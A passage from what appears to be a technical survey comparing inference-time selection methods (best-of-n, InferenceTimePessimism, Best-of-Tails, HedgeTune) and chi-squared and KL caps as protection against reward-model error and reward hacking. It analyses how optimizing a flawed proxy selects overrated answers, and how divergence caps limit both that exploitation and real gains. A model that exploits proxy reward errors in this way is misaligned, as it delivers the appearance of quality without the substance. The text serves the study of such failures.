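| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.0499 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Spurious | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

Always returning the good answer gives a win rate of 97.5%. The selector with M = 20 returns the spurious answer 0.2% of the time and has a win rate of 97.3%. Best-of-n reaches its highest win rate, 96.3%, at n of about 109. The chi-squared method reaches its highest win rate, 93.7%, at β = 0.0026, where it returns the spurious answer 3.9% of the time. Its gap from 97.5% is about 19 times the selector's.

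The gap can also be large in absolute terms. If the good answer scored 0.001 instead of 0.05, no value of β would beat the base model's 50%, while the selector would still reach 97.3%.

The cause is the raw scores, not the limit on chi-squared. The selector with M = 20 has a chi-squared divergence of 19, so a cap of 19 would allow it. If the chi-squared method used each answer's average quantile instead of its score, it could also reach about 97.3%. The reward model in this example has a pairwise error of 0.0002 but a root mean squared error of 0.53, so the chi-squared method's guarantee would give no useful bound here.

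### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate measures how often answers lose but not how bad they are. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, just as it would if that answer were only slightly worse than all the others.

Suppose a policy's answers are usually 0.01 better than the base model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 2% of them are a full point worse. The win rate could be about 98%, yet the average true reward would fall by about 0.01. This matters when an answer can do real damage, as with medical advice or code that runs without review, but much less when users just pick the reply they like better.

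Sriraman and Block acknowledge the limitation in their Proposition 3. They give a region of answers the same top score, so no method can tell these answers apart. The true reward is zero on the small part of the region that the method favors most and very high on the rest. Because the true reward has no upper limit, the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large no matter how small the pairwise error is.

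Changing the comparison model also weakens the guarantees. Public benchmarks often measure the win rate against a strong model instead of the base model. This multiplies the error term by L, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison model to its probability under the base model. L is probably very large, because a strong model gives many answers that a weak base model almost never would.

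### Choosing a divergence for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues keep expected reward as the goal but vary the divergence. Their method, Best-of-Tails, penalizes the Tsallis divergence of order α:

(the base-model average of w^α − 1) / (α − 1).

The Tsallis divergence equals chi-squared at order 2 and approaches KL as the order approaches 1. For best-of-100 without ties, it is 3.62 at order 1, 11.4 at order 1.5 and 49.25 at order 2.

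Their formula weights an answer with score r by

[1 + (α − 1) × r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The weights are exponential in the score near order 1 and linear at order 2. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of an answer scoring 0.5 in the exponential case, 2.9 times at order 1.5 and 1.8 times at order 2.

For each prompt, the method estimates κ, the measure described earlier of crowding near the maximum score. It then sets the order to α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts. With that choice, the median prompt gets order 1.5, and prompts with more crowding get an order closer to 2.

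κ doesn't measure errors, so the method can adjust selection in the wrong direction. It is cautious on an easy prompt with many excellent answers, where selecting hard would do no harm. If the reward model wrongly gives 0.9 to one worthless answer in 1,000 and scores all the others close to 0.5, κ can be small, and the method selects harder even though the highest score is wrong.

In the experiments described in the previous section, Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with n up to 1,024. They also tested it on 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia as the base model and another reward model as the judge.

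Like best-of-n, soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined as n grew. The chi-squared method levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks and mostly held them. Best-of-Tails beat every alternative with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, but it matched best-of-n with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, and ended up close to the chi-squared method with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

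### The missing threshold

The early levelling-off may come from the missing threshold in Hsu and colleagues' version of the chi-squared method, described in the previous section. Under a KL penalty, rescaling the weights can replace the threshold, but at any order above 1 this gives a different policy. The paper's appendix mentions a constant that would supply the threshold, but the final formula and the published algorithm omit it.

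One of their tests suggests that the experiments also left out the threshold. On GSM8K with n = 1,024, they lowered λ from 1 to 0.001. With the threshold, the chi-squared method should have moved towards best-of-n as the penalty approached zero. Instead, they report that its performance stayed stable, as expected without the threshold, because the weights then become proportional to the scores. This evidence is indirect because the paper didn't include the promised code.

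If the baseline had no threshold, the experiments don't show that Best-of-Tails beats InferenceTimePessimism or that InferenceTimePessimism saturates early. The theoretical comparison has the same problem. Hsu and colleagues argue that order 2 is safe for prompts with many high scores because its distortion stays bounded even as λ goes to zero. This bound holds for their formula but not for the exact chi-squared solution, which approaches best-of-n in that limit.

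The omission would also limit how strongly Best-of-Tails can select. At order 1.5, its weights could grow no faster than the square of the score, so on a prompt with an average score of 0.5, no answer could become more than four times as likely. The reported gains would be hard to explain if selection were this weak on half the prompts, so the code may differ from the formula.

### Tuning the strength instead of the divergence

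Khalaf and colleagues accept that the true reward will peak and try to stop there. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, can tune best-of-n, soft best-of-n or their own variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. It needs a set of base-model answers with both proxy and true reward scores:

1. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
2. For each possible n, use the scored answers to estimate how the average true reward changes as n rises. For best-of-n, the rate of change is the average of (true reward) × (1/n + ln u) over the answers that best-of-n would select.
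3. Find the n at which this rate is zero, and round it.

For soft best-of-n, the algorithm keeps n fixed and tunes β. The corresponding condition is that the true reward and the quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers, so a higher proxy rank no longer goes with higher quality.

Their Theorem 1 states that the average of any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the average rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and then climbs towards 1. A search for a point where the average's rate of change is zero could stop at the trough. The claim holds if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy rank increases.

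The main practical difficulty is getting the true reward scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger reward model or a language model judge. Large n also requires many labels, because best-of-100 takes 63% of its answers from the top 1%, and the top 1% of a 1,000-answer calibration set is only ten answers.

A synthetic test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward among the top scores. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The comparison used the same n for both methods, not the best n for ordinary best-of-n.

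They also trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning n or β found the peak when the true reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was the base model. For developers without true reward scores, Khalaf and colleagues recommend an ordinary search over settings.

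### When smoothing helps

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, ask when soft best-of-n should beat ordinary best-of-n. They measure error by

ε_β = (1/β) × ln(the base-model average of e^(β × error²)).

This is close to the mean squared error when β is small and approaches the square of the largest error as β grows. It puts a lot of weight on rare large errors. Even a normally distributed error with variance σ² makes it infinite once β reaches 1/(2σ²), so the analysis relies on bounded rewards.

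Let C_p be 1 divided by the base probability of the answers with the highest proxy reward, and C_t the same for the highest true reward. With unlimited draws, their bound on the regret of soft best-of-n against the best possible policy is

√ε_β × (√C_p + √C_t) + ln(C_t)/β.

For ordinary best-of-n, the largest error replaces √ε_β and the last term disappears. So smoothing gives a better bound if it reduces the error term by more than ln(C_t)/β. If the reward model is perfect, there is no error to reduce, so ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

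These comparisons are between upper bounds, which can be very loose. In the earlier example where one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 1, suppose the best answers have a base probability of 0.1. The bound for ordinary best-of-n is about 35, and the best choice of β lowers it to about 3. Rewards only run from 0 to 1, so neither bound is informative here.

Aminian and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They sampled answers from the 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2, scored them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model to judge their quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline.

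### If every method could be tuned perfectly

Under all these methods, an answer's probability relative to the base model rises or stays the same as its score increases. Any policy with this property is a weighted mix of top-1/M selectors with different values of M. Its average true reward is therefore a weighted average of theirs, so the best single selector does at least as well as the mix. The same argument works for win rate.

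For example, suppose true reward equals the proxy quantile up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. The table shows each method at its best setting, with as many draws as it needs and proxy quantiles as scores.

| Method | Best setting | Average true reward | Worthless answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 0.45 | 5.0% |
| Soft best-of-n | β = 4.6 | 0.59 | 20.8% |
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 | 18.5% |
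| Chi-squared penalty | chi-squared = 1.6 | 0.65 | 18.5% |
| Top-1/M selector | M = 3.2 | 0.69 | 16.0% |

The advantage depends on knowing the right M. In the previous section's example, the top-scoring answer was either worthless or as good as its score. Sampling from the top tenth does better than the chi-squared method with β = 0.05 in the bad case, with a true reward of 0.45 versus 0.41, but worse in the good case, with 0.55 versus 0.60. Using a single M for all prompts can also do worse than a method that uses the scores to adjust its strength for each prompt, and the best M may require more draws than best-of-n would use.

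I therefore think the choice of divergence matters less than whether the developer can measure true reward on the actual task. The simple selector is hard to improve on when those measurements are good. Otherwise, the choice depends on which assumption about the error seems most credible.

| Method | What it limits | What its guarantee assumes about error | What the developer must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
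| InferenceTimePessimism | Chi-squared, through a penalty | Small mean squared error; bounded scores | β |
| Best-of-n | Density ratio, at n | Few misordered pairs for win rate; small mean squared error for expected reward | n |
| Top-1/M selector | Density ratio, at M | Few misordered pairs | M |
| Best-of-Tails | Tsallis divergence of order 1 to 2, through a penalty | Small mean squared error; more danger when many scores are near the maximum | λ, κ₀ and the number of top scores used |
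| Soft best-of-n | KL, through β and n | Bounded rewards; few large errors | β and n |
| HedgeTune | Nothing directly; it sets the strength of another method | True reward has a single peak as selection gets stronger | Nothing by hand, but it needs true reward scores |

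## How much improvement does a chi-squared cap rule out?

A chi-squared cap limits how much proxy error a policy can exploit, but it limits real improvement by the same formula. It rules out little improvement when the true reward varies smoothly around its average, and a great deal when success is rare under the base model.

### The same inequality for error and improvement

The identity behind the chi-squared bound on proxy error also holds for the true reward, whose average changes by its covariance with the density ratio under the base model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this identity to predict the gain of the best KL-penalized policy from base-model samples, before any training. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the true reward gives

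gain in true reward ≤ σ × √B,

where B is the cap and σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward under the base model. At 49.25, the chi-squared of best-of-100, the limit is 7.02 standard deviations, the same as for the error.

The cap restricts good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers 0.1% of the time, and one is excellent while the other is worthless but overrated. Raising either answer's probability to 10% gives a chi-squared divergence of 9.8.

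### When right answers are rare

Suppose an answer is either right or wrong, and the base model is right with probability p. The true reward then has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the best success rate under a cap B is

p + √(B × p(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1.

A policy reaches this limit by multiplying the probability of every right answer by one factor and dividing the probability of every wrong answer by another, where both factors are greater than 1. If its success rate is q, its chi-squared is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and its KL is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

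The table shows the highest success rate possible under a KL cap and under a chi-squared cap, each set to the value for best-of-100 when there are no ties. It also shows the success rate of best-of-100 with a perfect grader.

| Base success rate | KL cap of 3.62 | Chi-squared cap of 49.25 | Best-of-100 | Chi-squared for certain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 71% | 63% | 99 |
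| 1 in 1,000 | 62% | 22% | 9.5% | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 31% | 0.70% | 0.01% | 999,999 |

At a base rate of one in a million, the chi-squared cap allows a success rate of about 0.7%, and the KL cap allows about 31%, which is about 44 times as high. Both are far above what 100 draws can achieve. A sampler would need about 7,000 draws to reach 0.7% and about 365,000 to reach 31%.

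Certain success requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million, but these numbers differ only because they are on different scales. Van Erven and Harremoës show that restricting a distribution to an event of probability p gives a Rényi divergence of −ln p from the original at every order, so the order-2 divergence, ln(1 + chi-squared), is also 13.8 nats.

The caps differ because of policies that only sometimes succeed. The policy with a 31% success rate has a KL of 3.62 but a chi-squared of about 94,000.

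These figures are also the lowest possible for a given success rate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that among policies that are always right, the one with the lowest KL keeps the base model's relative probabilities for all right answers. That policy also has the lowest chi-squared. A policy that always returns the same right answer, with a base probability of one in 100 million, has a KL of 18.4 nats and a chi-squared of about 100 million.

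Training with a right-or-wrong reward doesn't favor the broader policy. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the ideal policy exactly, weakening the KL penalty pushes training towards a few right answers. A trained policy may therefore reach a chi-squared cap well before the point given in the table.

### When the price is small

For a normally distributed true reward, the KL bound limits the gain to σ × √(2 × KL). Since KL is at most ln(1 + chi-squared), a chi-squared cap of B limits the gain to

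σ × √(2 × ln(1 + B)).

With B at 49.25, this is 2.80 standard deviations, much less than the 7.02 that the variance alone would allow. The best policy under the cap, which has the same form as InferenceTimePessimism's target policy, gains 2.52. Best-of-100 gains 2.51 if its reward model ranks answers perfectly, so it is almost as good as the best policy with the same chi-squared.

A KL cap of 3.62 nats allows a gain of up to 2.69, only 0.17 more than the chi-squared cap of 49.25 allows. The policy that achieves this gain shifts the normal distribution upwards without changing its spread. Van Erven and Harremoës's formula for normal distributions implies that shifting the mean by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of e^(m²) − 1. For a shift of 2.69, chi-squared is about 1,380, so the chi-squared cap rules out this policy, but it allows another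 with 94% of the gain.

| Gain in standard deviations | Lowest KL | Chi-squared of the shifted normal | Lowest chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 54 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 215 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 million | 9,000 |

The shifted policy has a high chi-squared because its density ratio grows exponentially with the reward, so a few extreme answers contribute most of the total. Best-of-n needs about 445 draws to gain 3 standard deviations. Its chi-squared is then about 220, close to the lowest possible for that gain.

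Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed the √(2 × KL) ceiling when rewards have normal or lighter tails. The ceiling can be higher only if the base model's rewards have a heavier upper tail. Rare success is an extreme case of such a tail. If the base model is right once in a million tries, the reward for a right answer is 1,000 standard deviations above the average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close real methods come to the KL limit, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, stayed well below it even after extensive tuning. The comparison uses the reward the methods optimize, so it doesn't test for reward hacking.

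### Long answers

The calculations so far treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model chooses every token in it. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence of any order adds over independent steps. The KL of the whole answer is therefore the sum of the KLs of such steps, while 1 + chi-squared multiplies from step to step. For small changes, the chi-squared of one step is about twice its KL.

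Suppose each of 1,000 tokens is an independent choice between two words that the base model finds equally likely, and a new policy picks the better word 57% of the time. Each token has a KL of 0.01 nats and a chi-squared of 0.02. The whole answer has a KL of 10 nats and a chi-squared of 1.02^1000 − 1, or about 4 × 10^8.

A fixed cap therefore allows smaller changes per token in longer answers. With a chi-squared cap of 50, a policy that changes every token equally can pick the better word 60% of the time in a 100-token answer, 53% in a 1,000-token answer and 51% in a 10,000-token answer. The number of better words rises by about two standard deviations in each case, which is a smaller share of a longer answer.

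A fixed KL cap has the same problem, since the change it allows per token also shrinks with the square root of the length. But to permit a given change per token, a chi-squared cap has to grow much faster with length than a KL cap does. Keeping the 57% rate in a 2,000-token answer requires 20 nats of KL, twice as many as before, but a chi-squared of about 1.6 × 10^17.

Changing every token independently also raises chi-squared more than necessary for a given improvement. In the 1,000-token example, the 57% rate is a gain of about 4.5 standard deviations in the number of better words. A policy that reweighted whole answers based on their number of better words could achieve the same gain at a chi-squared of roughly 70,000. Best-of-100 also selects whole answers, and its chi-squared is at most 49.25 at any length. With a perfect ranking, it would raise the share of better words to 54%, slightly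 more than the token-by-token policy can reach under a cap of 50.

Real tokens aren't independent, and many differences in wording don't affect quality. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore use the coverage profile, which is the probability that an answer drawn from the target policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the base model. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, this probability determines how far best-of-n can fall short of the target when n is on the order of N. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL from the target grew in proportion to answer length but the coverage profile hardly changed, so a large divergence over a long answer doesn't mean that sampling will fail.

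Laidlaw and colleagues measure chi-squared between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, averaged over time. In the 1,000-token example, chi-squared is 0.02 if the state ignores the earlier words. If the state includes all the text so far, averaging over positions only lowers chi-squared from 4 × 10^8 to about 2 × 10^7.

Changes to a small share of tokens can add up to a very large divergence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, a school maths competition, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about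 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%.

The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. At each of these positions, the base model preferred a different token, so it gave the trained model's token a probability of at most 1/2. The density ratio therefore at least doubled about 250 times. This makes the average KL at least 170 nats, which implies a chi-squared above 10^73.

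A policy with a much smaller chi-squared could in principle reach the same accuracy. If the base model solved every problem 10% of the time, raising that to 18.4% would take a chi-squared of only 0.08. A cap of 50 would rule out the mixed policy, but not necessarily its gain in accuracy. However, it is difficult to find such a policy without already knowing which answers are right.

### Sampling and training

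A method that returns one of n draws has a chi-squared divergence of at most n − 1, so a higher cap doesn't restrict it. A lower cap can, and more draws then stop helping beyond some point. That could partly explain the early levelling-off that Hsu and colleagues reported.

Training has no such limit, so a chi-squared cap can exclude policies that no practical amount of sampling would imitate. Whether this rules out any improvement depends on how often the trained model solves problems that the base model almost never solves.

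In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four physics and maths test sets, after subtracting the effect of the reverse cases. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or being right more reliably. On 144 physics problems, only the trained model had succeeded, but only 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

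*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger effect for models that write formal program specifications. Within 256 samples, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

Neither test shows how large a cap would have been necessary, because models with very different success rates can fail all 256 attempts at a problem. A model that is right 1% of the time has an 8% chance of failing them all, and raising its success rate to 100% would require a chi-squared divergence of only 99. If the model is right once in a million tries, the required divergence is about a million.

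Some developers have removed or loosened even the KL limit. *DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty for models that reason at length, on the grounds that these models can move far from the initial model during training. It also replaces the learned reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes one source of reward hacking.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty could come to dominate the training objective and slow further learning. Its method therefore keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference policy to a recent version of the trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such resets worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start or weakening it on a schedule.

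If the reference policy is reset at each stage, a chi-squared cap limits each step but not the total distance from the original base model. For a base model that is right once in a million tries, a cap of 49.25 per stage allows a success rate of at most 0.7% after the first stage, 59% after the second and 100% after the third. An overrated answer with the same base probability could become just as common. The reward model's error on the original base model's answers therefore soon becomes a poor guide to its error on the current policy's answers.

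### Does a cap only help a capable base model?

Kwa thinks limits like those Laidlaw and colleagues propose are quite restrictive. Such limits prevent a policy from making any outcome exponentially more likely than the base model does, so Kwa expects them to be useful mainly when the base model is already capable.

In the rare-success table, a cap of 49.25 lets a one-in-a-million success become about 7,000 times as likely, which is still only a 0.7% success rate. If the task is to find an idea the base model would almost never write, a cap strict enough to offer much protection will usually rule out reliable success.

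A strict cap can still leave room for a strong policy if the base model is good enough. By the same calculation, a policy that always succeeds needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 1/p − 1, where p is the base model's success rate. Raising p from one in a million to one in 100 lowers this minimum from about a million to 99.

The lower limit on regret that Huang and colleagues proved, of order √(Cε²), also falls when right answers are more likely under the base model. For a policy that draws only from those answers, the coverage coefficient C is 1/p, where p is their total probability under the base model. Making them 100 times as likely would therefore cut the limit to a tenth, provided the reward model's typical error ε stays the same.

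That condition matters because ε is an average over the base model's answers, and a new base model produces different ones. Improving the base model also takes training, which the later cap doesn't cover. If that training optimizes the same flawed reward model, it amounts to a reference reset. The reply is stronger if the improvement comes from ordinary pre-training or another source that doesn't exploit the reward model.

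### Improving coverage before selection

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. But the usual measure of its success, cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability the model gives to real text), can be misleading. In their graph-reasoning experiment, KL from the data distribution kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the saved version of the model with the lowest KL could be a worse starting point for best-of-n. They propose selecting among saved versions with a tournament aimed at coverage, and the winners did better in that experiment. They also prove that normalizing the gradient can improve coverage in a simplified model of training.

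Other methods make the answers more varied. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. They then trained the model to write each solution from the problem alone, without checking whether any were correct.

| Benchmark | Right on one try, before | Right on one try, after | Solved within 100 tries, before | Solved within 100 tries, after |
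|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The new model's single answers were slightly worse than the original's, but it solved many more problems with repeated sampling. Across the three benchmarks, it solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed to solve in 200 attempts each, and failed to solve only 37 that the original had solved. Training on five independently written solutions changed the results at 100 tries by between −3.4 and +1.8 points, so the variety in the new model's answers came from showing the model its earlier attempts. The gains also appeared on problems left out of the training set.

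Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, helped less. On HumanEval+, the model solved 91.0% of problems within 100 tries at the best temperature, and performance fell steeply at higher temperatures.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce coverage. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces part of the loss to problems the base model rarely solves. Small batches of training samples often contain no right answer to such a problem, and the trained model can stop producing one. Zhou trains normally on prompts where the base model has given enough right answers, and keeps the policy close to the base model on the riskier ones. On a test set of hard maths problems, this method improved both single-answer accuracy and coverage over standard training in three runs. Here, staying close to the base model preserved right answers that later selection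 could use.

These studies measured coverage on problems with checkable answers. A learned reward model could do worse on a more varied set of answers, because the set may contain more unusual wrong answers for it to overrate. A developer who makes the base model's answers more varied would therefore need to remeasure the reward model's error on the new answers before choosing n or a cap.
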